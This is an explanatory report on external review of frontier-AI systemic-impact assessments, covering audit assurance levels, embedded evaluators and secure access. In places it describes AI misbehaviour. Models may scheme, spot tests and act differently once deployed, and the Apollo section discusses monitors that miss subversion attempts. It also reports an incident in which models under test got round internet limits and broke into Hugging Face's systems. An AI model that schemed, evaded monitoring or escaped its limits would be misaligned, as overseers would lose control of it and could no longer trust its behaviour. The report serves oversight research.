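# Independent external review of systemic-impact assessments for high-capability AI: scope, independence and disclosure limits

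## What a systemic-impact assessment is and what it means to review one

A systemic-impact assessment is a written judgement of how a high-capability AI deployment affects the balance of power in society and the stability of systems that many people depend on. A deployment is high-capability if it uses a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) at scale or in a powerful institution, including inside the company that built the model. In an independent external review, a person or body outside the assessed organisation examines the assessment and reports their own judgement. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether to require such reviews, how much to show the reviewers, who should choose them, and how much the public should be able to read.

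There is no standard document called a systemic-impact assessment, but at least four kinds of existing document contain parts of one. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Some also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models are, often with a private and a public version. European law requires certain users of AI, including public bodies, to carry out fundamental-rights impact assessments, which deal with the people a system affects. The largest online platforms write assessments of the risks their services pose to such things as elections and public health. Each kind of document was developed for its own purpose, and none focuses on who gains power over whom when an AI system is deployed, or on what else would fail if that system did.

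The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains what "systemic risk" means under the EU's AI Act. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice (the Code, from here on) that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the Act. Under the Code, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market and could spread at scale. Bankers use the term differently, to mean the danger that one failure spreads until the whole system stops working. The risk that a terrorist builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help is systemic under the Code, even though it involves no such system failure.

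### Power and fragility

Power asymmetry, the first half of the assessment, means a lasting gain in one actor's ability to decide for, watch or coerce others, without matching checks on that actor. For example, a tax authority that uses AI to find more fraud gains power over taxpayers, but the balance changes little if courts and auditors get better at checking its findings at the same pace.

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They examine the extreme case, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to disempower most people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse. Few single deployments could do that, but the routes they describe can begin with ordinary ones. One party has better models than everyone else, an institution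 comes to depend on a system it can no longer replace, or a leader stops needing the officials and soldiers who could once have refused an order. An assessment that waited for the extreme case would come too late to be useful, so the threshold for assessment here is lower.

The other half, systemic fragility, is the tendency of many organisations to fail together because they depend on the same model, supplier or behaviour. Suppose ten firms each run an AI system that breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all ten happen on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten firms run the same system and it breaks down for everyone at once, the chance is one in a hundred. Each firm would measure the same 1% breakdown rate in both cases, so the fragility is easy to miss when looking at any one firm.

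Concentration often creates both power and fragility. Stead and Hobbs report, as evidence about power, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. The same concentration means that a fault at one of these companies would affect a great many organisations at once.

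### Ten banks and a ministry

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates this. A developer supplies the same AI agent system (software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to ten banks and a government ministry. The banks use it to decide on loans, watch for fraud and move money. The ministry uses it to screen benefit claims and choose whom to investigate. The developer keeps a stronger version for itself and uses it for its own research.

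On power, the assessment might start with how many more claimants the ministry can now watch, and whether a claimant can still get a person to reverse a decision. It would also have to cover the developer's power over its eleven customers, some of whom may have laid off the staff who used to do the work. A developer in that position can raise its prices, change the system's behaviour with an update, or threaten to leave.

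In the stronger version, a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They worry that a company could build up power this way without outsiders noticing, and that this could harm democratic institutions. The eleven customers would not learn of it from their own contracts.

The most obvious example of fragility is a faulty update that stops payments at ten banks on the same morning. But ten copies of one system can also cause harm without breaking down. They may all turn down the same kind of borrower, so that a person refused by one bank is also refused by the other nine, or they may all react to a market rumour by selling the same asset. An attacker who learns to fool one copy can probably fool them all. The ministry that people would turn to if their money froze also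 runs on the same system.

No participant has all the facts that such an assessment needs. A bank knows how it uses the system but little about how the other nine use it. The developer knows who its customers are, but not necessarily what they do with the product. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its Claude models, the US company Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about the nature of outside use than about its own, although it expected major governments to use its most capable model to a substantial degree. Whoever writes the assessment must gather information across organisations or state plainly what is missing.

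### What there is to check

A reviewer of the developer's assessment could check four different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

One question for a reviewer is whether the scope is complete. If the assessment covers the banks and omits the stronger in-house model, it will mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that setting the scope, an early planning step, determines which kinds of impact get emphasis, which stakeholders take part and how much risk counts as acceptable. They add that most AI-specific risk-management standards date from before frontier models and address narrow systems. So a reviewer who suspects an omission has no settled checklist to cite.

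The reviewer separately assesses whether the evidence is sound. This involves checking whether the developer tested the agent under conditions like a bank's, whether the tests measured what the developer thinks they measure, and whether the developer reported unfavorable results along with the rest.

A review can also examine whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, since even sound evidence can fall short of what a report claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, since a risk can be very low even if the report on it fails to show this. METR (2026) published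 the original review together with an updated one, which addressed changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

The last step is deciding whether to proceed, since a developer can assess a model carefully and then ignore the assessment when launching it. Developers who have signed the European Commission's Code may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must explain to the Commission's AI Office how they decided. They must also examine separately whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

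Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, divides the work in a similar way. Outside reviewers comment on the reasoning in risk reports, and about once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The yearly check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The arrangement is weakest on scope. The first topic on the reviewers' list is whether a report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks", and Anthropic identifies those risks. Reviewers may publish any concern that does not reveal confidential information, so they could object that a risk is missing, but Anthropic does not commit to asking them whether one is.

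### Who does the checking

Internal reviewers know where to look and can usually see most of the relevant material, but they work for the same company as the people they check. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on aims of their own and contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an independent review by METR. Only METR's is an external review in the sense used here.

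A hired reviewer is an outsider whom the company chooses and pays, as companies commonly do with financial auditors. A company may also invite a reviewer who takes no fee, but its choice of reviewer still matters. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers who have such an interest or close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, but it draws up the shortlist itself.

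Reviewers with inside access whom the company neither chose nor pays are harder to find. Regulators are the obvious candidates where the law gives them the power. Civil-society groups are independent but mostly have to work from outside. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence covering 37 indicators, drawn mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The companies had no say over the institute's choice of graders, but the institute could not independently verify individual companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

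In the invented case, a banking supervisor would be the strongest reviewer of this kind for half the problem, because it could demand records from all ten banks and see what no single bank sees. But it might have no right to examine the developer's private model.

### What outsiders have reviewed so far

Few outside reviews of frontier developers have been published, and they concentrate on what a model might do by itself or help someone do. After the 2025 pilot report, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same risk in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. The review on automated research followed. Anthropic has since cited METR's external testing as consistent with its own view that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, poses a low risk in automated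 AI research. Other outside reviews cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. No published outside review appears to cover a full assessment of power or fragility.

The European Commission's Code already mentions the subject. The examples that signatories draw on when they list possible risks include concentration of power, critical sectors and infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes. Under the Code, contributing features of a systemic risk also include its potential to set off chain reactions and the ability of a few actors or events to cause disproportionate harm. A signatory that supplied ten banks and a ministry would therefore have good reason to list both concentration of power and fragility as risks.

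They may not stay on the list, because the signatory itself analyses the candidates and decides which are systemic risks from its model. Only four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These overlap only slightly with the impacts discussed here. An AI-enabled attack that took down the banks would count as cyber offence, but an outage at ten banks caused by a bad update would not fall under any of the four. The Code applies to model providers, so the banks and the ministry have no commitments under it as users.

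Anthropic's own documents cover only part of this subject. Its policy counts "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic risk, and cites rapid disruption of the global balance of power as one reason to worry about automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Its February 2026 risk report therefore treats a shift of power within or between nations as a possible result of automated research, and rates the overall risk from such research as very low. The report also considers that a model might sabotage decisions within governments, but none of its four threat models covers officials using a perfectly obedient model to control citizens. For concerns beyond those four, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, but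 neither is a risk report that an outsider reviews.

A wider survey, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), had similar results. It scored 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for an unaddressed risk to 3 for one with both provisions and enforcement. The average was 0.64. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework 0.0. They scored higher, 1.3 and 1.0, on governance and institutional risks, which include concentration among AI laboratories, but a 1 means only that a document refers to the risk. These are one author's scores, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. The independent graders have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the real-world harms that its measures of current harm do not capture.

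People who want outsiders to examine these questions hold four main positions on how to do it. Some want independent auditors with deep access, because only someone who sees roughly what the staff see can test a company's claims. Others want the company to set the terms, since it must protect its secrets and can begin without waiting for a law. A third group favors public authority, because only the state can compel a company to open its files and act on what reviewers find. A fourth group prefers public evidence that anyone can read, test and dispute to a verdict they must take on faith.

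## The case for independent auditors with deep access

Suppose the developer in the invented case announces that its staff cannot quietly change how the ministry's system picks people to investigate. Checking this claim requires examining permission settings, update logs and what engineers do in an emergency. The developer has a good reason to keep these details private, since an attacker could use them to break in, and most people would understand little of the logs. Supporters of independent auditing therefore argue that a qualified outsider must examine the material in private and publish a conclusion that everyone else can rely on.

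*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines such auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The evaluation is needed because a company can be truthful about poor practices. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, so they know the practical obstacles well but also have an interest in the field's growth.

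### Why outsiders would need to go inside

Most outside evaluators have only been able to send a model questions shortly before release and study its answers. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that this misses too much. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A scheming model could do damage inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

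Models can also detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that can deceive and recognises a test could behave well until deployment and differently afterwards. Evaluators would need to study its internal workings to detect this.

An incident in 2026 gave the argument some support. Models that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

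Apollo is concerned with rogue models, but the point about procedures applies even more strongly to power and fragility. The same model gives the ministry far more power over claimants if no official can overrule it, and testing the model could not reveal whether any official can.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave the review to a company's own staff. Staff may fail to foresee how a product will affect people outside the company, and safety teams come under pressure to approve a release on time. An auditor who visits several developers can also compare them and notice a weakness they share, which no single developer is in a position to do.

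Brundage and colleagues also point to industries that already give outsiders access. Companies show financial auditors their accounts, hire penetration testers to break into their computers, and open sensitive files to possible buyers under strict rules. The United States began requiring drug makers to seek approval before selling a medicine only after a toxic preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Brundage and colleagues hope that AI auditing can be established without a disaster first. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

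Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add that on-site review is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But inspectors in those industries are often public officials with statutory powers, so the comparison supports deep access better than it supports private auditors. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also think it unwise to give any single institution most of the power over AI oversight.

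### What the auditors would do

The eight design principles in *Frontier AI Auditing* begin with scope. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would examine the whole company to avoid missing systems such as a stronger model kept in-house. Even findings about the right system may be wrong a month later if the developer has connected it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors because they come from treating a partial view as the whole.

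Auditors should also state how much assurance each audit gives. Their access should be deep enough to support that assurance and secure enough for the developer to agree to it, which might mean working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. The developer should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, since it could then prepare for them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it in their findings.

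Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring, and they want a favourable conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. Their remaining principles call for independent expert auditors, rigorous work, and clear reporting. The board would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

### Four levels of assurance

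Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level so that readers know how far to trust a conclusion. Auditors at the two lowest levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them.

An AAL-1 audit, which gives limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. Auditors query several versions of the system, switch safety filters on and off, and see a few internal documents. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They would find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but nothing that the company deliberately hid. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report one of the first audits at this level.

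AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. Auditors get a partial view of a system's internals and can test it without its safeguards. They read the company's unredacted safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), sample its training logs and interview staff in several departments. They also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks could expose carelessness, rules that staff ignore, or a habit of reporting only good results, but would not reliably expose a secret training run.

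At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for years, has full access to the models and may look into any system or decision. Automated monitoring alerts the auditors to changes, and someone other than the company must pay them. The auditors should be able to detect most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues accept that someone deeply suspicious of the company would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

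AAL-4, very high assurance, is for people who assume that the company is trying to cheat and has the resources to do it well. Several teams work independently, inspectors arrive at short notice, and special hardware and tamper-evident logs record what the company's computers have run. These measures should detect even small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues model this level on arms-control verification and suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to trust that the other is complying with shared safety standards. Governments would probably have to take part.

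An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, by the paper's very uncertain estimate. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-1 audit would tell the ten banks something about the system they had bought, provided the developer was honest, and almost nothing about the in-house version. Assuming honesty is also riskier on questions of power than on ordinary faults, because a developer usually wants to know about a bug, but one that is gaining power over a ministry has a motive to play it down. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels may suit cases where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. By that reasoning, the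 half of a systemic-impact assessment that covers power deserves at least AAL-2.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access close to that of its own staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host them. Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

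These trials do not exactly match the levels of the assurance scale. The METR employee had deeper access than an AAL-1 auditor would, but stayed for a much shorter time than AAL-2 requires. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle before such work becomes routine.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; those agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All of these at a minimum |
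| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously, with flexible periodic reviews as a stopgap |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
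| What terms apply? | Rules on access, information security, evaluators' independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, only that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government body | The senior employee first, then the board, then government if other means fail |

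The first row concerns AI agents that work inside the developer. Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the agents' important activities and reliably flag harmful behaviour, whether anyone follows up, and whether agents can get around their restrictions. To assess alignment, they would look for deception or test-gaming at every stage of a model's life and consider whether today's techniques will still work on more capable models. Charnock and colleagues chose these areas because they matter for the risks of internal AI use, seem possible to assess soon, and are hard to judge from outside.

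They want evaluators eventually to check how well a developer protects assets such as model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and whether it keeps any future promise to limit the pace of development. Both checks have some connection with power, since a thief who copies a model gains its abilities. But an evaluator doing either would not ask what the ministry can now do to claimants, or what would happen if ten banks lost the same system at once.

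The recommended access has a drawback for such questions. Evaluators would see what comparable employees see, and could get more on request unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse. That is generous access to the developer's own information, but evaluators would still know no more than the developer's staff about how each bank uses the system.

The proposed reporting rules are stricter than those in many current arrangements. Each quarterly report would give the evaluators' findings, evidence and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer had not yet acted on. The developer could remove sensitive material but not a finding it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether a removal mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that all this takes staff time and that evaluators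 on site may come across trade secrets by accident. They propose supervising these evaluators, limiting what they take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

### Testing claims one at a time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer decide what to examine by starting from the developer's safety claims, then try to verify or falsify each one. For scheming, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that any developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests find no tendency to do so, the model never tried to do so during internal use, and monitoring would detect reasoning aimed at subversion. A six-person Apollo team is to examine these matters during a four-month pilot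 at OpenAI.

A clean monitoring record is good evidence that nothing happened only if the monitors work well. If a model tried to subvert its developers three times, and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that they missed all three would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), by monika_j and Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, therefore asks separately whether monitors run everywhere the company uses its models, whether they would detect a rogue model, and whether there is reason to trust the monitors themselves.

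Apollo's claims are all about models' behaviour, but a reviewer could use the same method on the invented case. On power, the developer might claim, "We cannot change whom the ministry's system selects for investigation unless the ministry has tested and approved the change." One unapproved change that altered the selections would falsify this claim. To test it, a reviewer could list every change made in the past year to the model, its instructions and its data sources, and check that each has a signed approval. The reviewer could then run the same set of old benefit claims through the system before and after each change to see whether the selections shifted. The reviewer could also try to make a harmless change through the emergency route on a test copy.

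Even if the claim passes every test, the ministry might still find it very hard to refuse an update. The developer might stop supporting the old version after 30 days, and the ministry might have laid off the investigators who used to do the work by hand. To find this out, the reviewer would need the contract and the ministry's staffing records.

A claim about fragility might be that if the system fails at all ten banks at once, each bank can keep payments moving for 48 hours without it. Each bank could pass its own drill even if all ten planned to call the same backup contractor, which could serve only three banks at a time. In a real outage, seven banks would then be left without help. Only a joint exercise or the contractor's own records would expose the problem, and the developer has neither. The reviewer would need the banks to cooperate, or a supervisor who could compel them to. Brundage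 and colleagues do not discuss audits of companies that only use other companies' models, although they say checks on particular sectors and deployments should accompany audits of developers.

### Risks that nobody makes a claim about

If a reviewer only checks claims, a developer can avoid an awkward test by making no claim on the subject. For example, if the developer never says that the ministry could manage without it, the reviewer has no claim to test.

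One good reply is that every developer must be able to make Apollo's four claims, so a missing claim is itself a warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* also defines auditing to include judging practices against outside standards, whatever the company has said about them. Auditors may widen their inquiry as they learn more, and their report must list what it leaves out and why. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with broad access to find problems that nobody had thought to look for.

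All of these replies are more convincing for scheming than for power or fragility, because they need someone to write the list of required claims or the outside standard, and Apollo has done so for scheming. Brundage and colleagues focus on harms they can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. Their design leaves out structural risks, such as the gradual loss of human skills, economic transformation, and a society that suffers more from power cuts because it relies so heavily on AI. The last closely resembles the fragility of the ten banks. An auditor following their framework could investigate the faulty update that stopped payments, as a case of unintended behaviour, but might never ask why ten banks had come to depend on one system.

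Brundage and colleagues say that they are not opposed to auditing structural risks, and that readers can accept their methods while preferring a different scope. Much of the method would carry over, but auditors also need criteria. The criteria Brundage and colleagues use come largely from companies' safety policies, regulations and industry practice, which barely address power or fragility.

### Empty audits and scarce auditors

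Auditors can also follow every procedure and still miss what matters. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two notorious auditing failures, and concede that even after the reforms that followed Enron, financial auditing has continued to suffer from conflicts of interest and too much attention to procedure. Existing laws also give AI auditors few substantive safety standards to check against. They mostly just require a developer to have some kind of policy, so a developer with a vague one can easily comply.

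The proposed remedy is to keep the goals of auditing fixed and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests and try to break systems instead of working through a checklist. A new oversight body would set standards, inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It might also have a second team repeat an audit to see whether the result holds. The model for this body is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was one of the reforms after Enron. The problems that Brundage and colleagues describe have outlasted those reforms, so such a body would probably help but would not be enough by itself.

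Even an excellent audit may have no effect. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The rules on escalation and published follow-up in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* partly address this problem, because a board that ignored a serious finding would at least do so knowingly.

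Finding enough auditors may be harder than writing good rules for them. METR's first trial used one person for three weeks, and Apollo's pilot needs six people for four months to study one kind of risk at one company. Continuously assessing several areas at every frontier developer would take far more people and time. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in specialist subcontractors, that the field set up an accreditation programme, and that academics receive training to take part. They also want carefully limited legal protection for auditors, because auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine and might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

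Assessing power and fragility would require other specialists, such as payments engineers, bank examiners and lawyers who know how citizens challenge official decisions. Many already do related work outside AI, so the shortage may be less severe here. They would still need colleagues who can read a developer's logs. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to admit several organisations with different expertise. It also asks developers to give the public more information and independent researchers broader access, since embedded evaluators cannot meet every need for oversight.

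## The case for review on terms the company sets

Frontier developers mostly accept that outsiders should review their work, but they disagree with supporters of independent auditing about who should control the review. When a company sets the terms, it decides which outsiders to admit, what they see and which details they may publish. Developers defend this control by arguing that their staff know the systems best, that the company remains responsible for what its models do, that giving outsiders access can leak dangerous or valuable knowledge, and that a voluntary arrangement can begin before any law requires one.

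The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems and development processes so well. In the two early trials of embedded assessment, the outsiders at OpenAI struggled with the volume of material, but METR's employee at Anthropic found faults that people who knew the system well had missed.

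In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced work with the consulting firm, Anthropic wrote that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and do not reduce it. This is a good reason for a developer to keep the final decision on whether to release a model, but a weaker reason for letting the developer choose its examiners. Bank supervisors, for example, choose which examiners to send even though banks are responsible for their own loans.

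### Three uses for outsiders

The Forum lists three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, judge whether those tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, or review the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. In a robustness assessment, outsiders test the same safety claims with their own methods, which can include trying to break the model's safeguards. In a supplementary assessment, outsiders provide expertise or staff the developer lacks, for example in a classified field.

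The Forum had capabilities such as help with biological weapons in mind, but confirmation could also work for parts of an assessment of fragility. Suppose the developer in the invented case sends the same 1,000 made-up loan applications to each of the ten banks' versions of its system. Each version refuses 200, and the developer reports that 20 people were refused by all ten. The expected number would be practically zero (1,000 × 0.2¹⁰) if the refusals were unrelated, and 200 if the versions behaved identically. A reviewer could rerun the test to check the figure of 20, and could ask whether the applications resemble real ones, since a test with no self-employed applicants would miss any weakness that all ten versions share in judging them. Even a sound figure might not support a claim that the system shuts nobody out of credit.

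A robustness assessment could go further. The reviewer might feed all ten versions the same false market rumour and count how many try to sell. To assess effects on power, the reviewer might recruit people to pose as claimants who have obviously been wrongly refused, and record how many reach an official who can reverse the refusal. The second test would be especially useful because, as the Forum concedes, a review of documents shows how a system is meant to work but gives only a limited view of how it performs in practice. For example, the ministry's rules may let any official overrule the system even if none ever does.

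Using outside experts to supplement a developer's own staff suits systemic-impact assessments well, because few developers employ experts in payment systems or benefit appeals. But if an outside lawyer helps write the assessment, someone else would have to review it.

The Forum's guidance on when to use outside reviewers is harder to apply. Developers bring reviewers in when they expect outside review to be most useful, and in as much depth as they think useful. The case for doing so grows as a model approaches a dangerous capability threshold, and the Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far below one. A model's effects on power and fragility do not depend on such thresholds. A model that is useless to a bioterrorist could still give the ministry close control over claimants, and ten banks could depend on it as heavily as on a more dangerous model.

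### What access can leak

Developers' strongest argument for controlling access is security. An evaluator who can copy a model's weights could have them stolen, and one who learns how to defeat the model's safeguards could pass the method on. The danger to evaluators is practical, since METR reported in 2026 that attackers had been probing its systems.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the most systematic account of these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Their Access–Risk Matrix pairs each kind of access an evaluator might have with the attacks or accidents it could lead to. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much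 harder to bring about without it. A medium rating means the access helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly.

The table below lists the risks that Hurel and colleagues rate as high for each kind of access, and some of the safeguards they recommend against them.

| What the evaluator can reach | High risks | Some recommended safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Getting round safety rules | Time limits on testing; agreed procedures for disclosing flaws |
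| The model's internal workings, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure computing environments that block exports |
| The model's internal workings, to change | Tampering; getting round safety rules; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the review | Isolated environments for retraining; vetting of evaluators; login details that expire automatically |
| Settings and standing instructions | None | Stronger logins and staff training, against medium risks |
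| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure | Access only for those who need it; tools that detect data leaks |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; a duty to report incidents |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Access that outlasts the review | Automatic expiry; checklists for ending access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; access that outlasts the review | Hardware security keys; regular checks on who still has access |

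Even the most basic access to a model carries some risk. Someone who can only ask it questions might collect enough answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues rate this kind of theft as a medium risk. They consider the ability to change a model's internal workings the most dangerous kind of access, because a hidden change would affect everyone who used the model afterwards. Yet their list of safeguards has no separate entry for tampering.

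The ratings describe how much an attack depends on a kind of access, not how likely the attack is, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Companies disclose few incidents, and some of the listed threats remain hypothetical. In one of the closest real examples, in 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records and used the tokens to copy large amounts of data. The chatbot was not used to evaluate AI, but an evaluator's login details could be misused in the same way.

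Hurel and colleagues argue for matching security protections to the access evaluators receive, so that security concerns stop blocking useful work. They do not conclude that developers should keep evaluators out. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual safeguards, while the developer is responsible for the technical ones.

Some safeguards could weaken the review they protect. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which would help to detect theft. The recordings could also show the developer what the evaluators were testing, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe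 the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make it harder for auditors to compare developers.

The security argument is also weaker for the records that a review of power would need most. To learn whether the developer can change the ministry's system without permission, a reviewer needs contracts, approval logs and the system's settings. Only the settings have their own row in the matrix, and none of their risks is high. Contracts can hold commercial secrets, but a reviewer who reads one at the developer's office learns nothing that would help to steal a model. The danger of theft is a good argument for protecting weights, but it hardly applies to these records, so it is a weak reason to refuse all deep access.

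Anthropic told a committee of the British Parliament in December 2026 that publishing the material it had removed from a METR report could speed up other AI developers. In a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair accepted that there was a case for keeping such material from the public and asked to see it in confidence. A company might withhold this kind of information for safety, because it fears a dangerous race, or for commercial reasons, because it wants to stay ahead. An outsider cannot easily tell which reason applies, since both lead to the same redaction.

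### Starting before the law does

Anthropic noted when it announced its work with Accenture that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anyone drafting a law now would have little experience to draw on. Voluntary trials supply some, and they can start quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and by mid-October it had begun giving METR staff the promised access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

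The companies can also supply money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for such evaluations. On Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, either sum alone could in principle pay for several hundred moderate-assurance audits. The difficulty is that much of the money comes from a company under review. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

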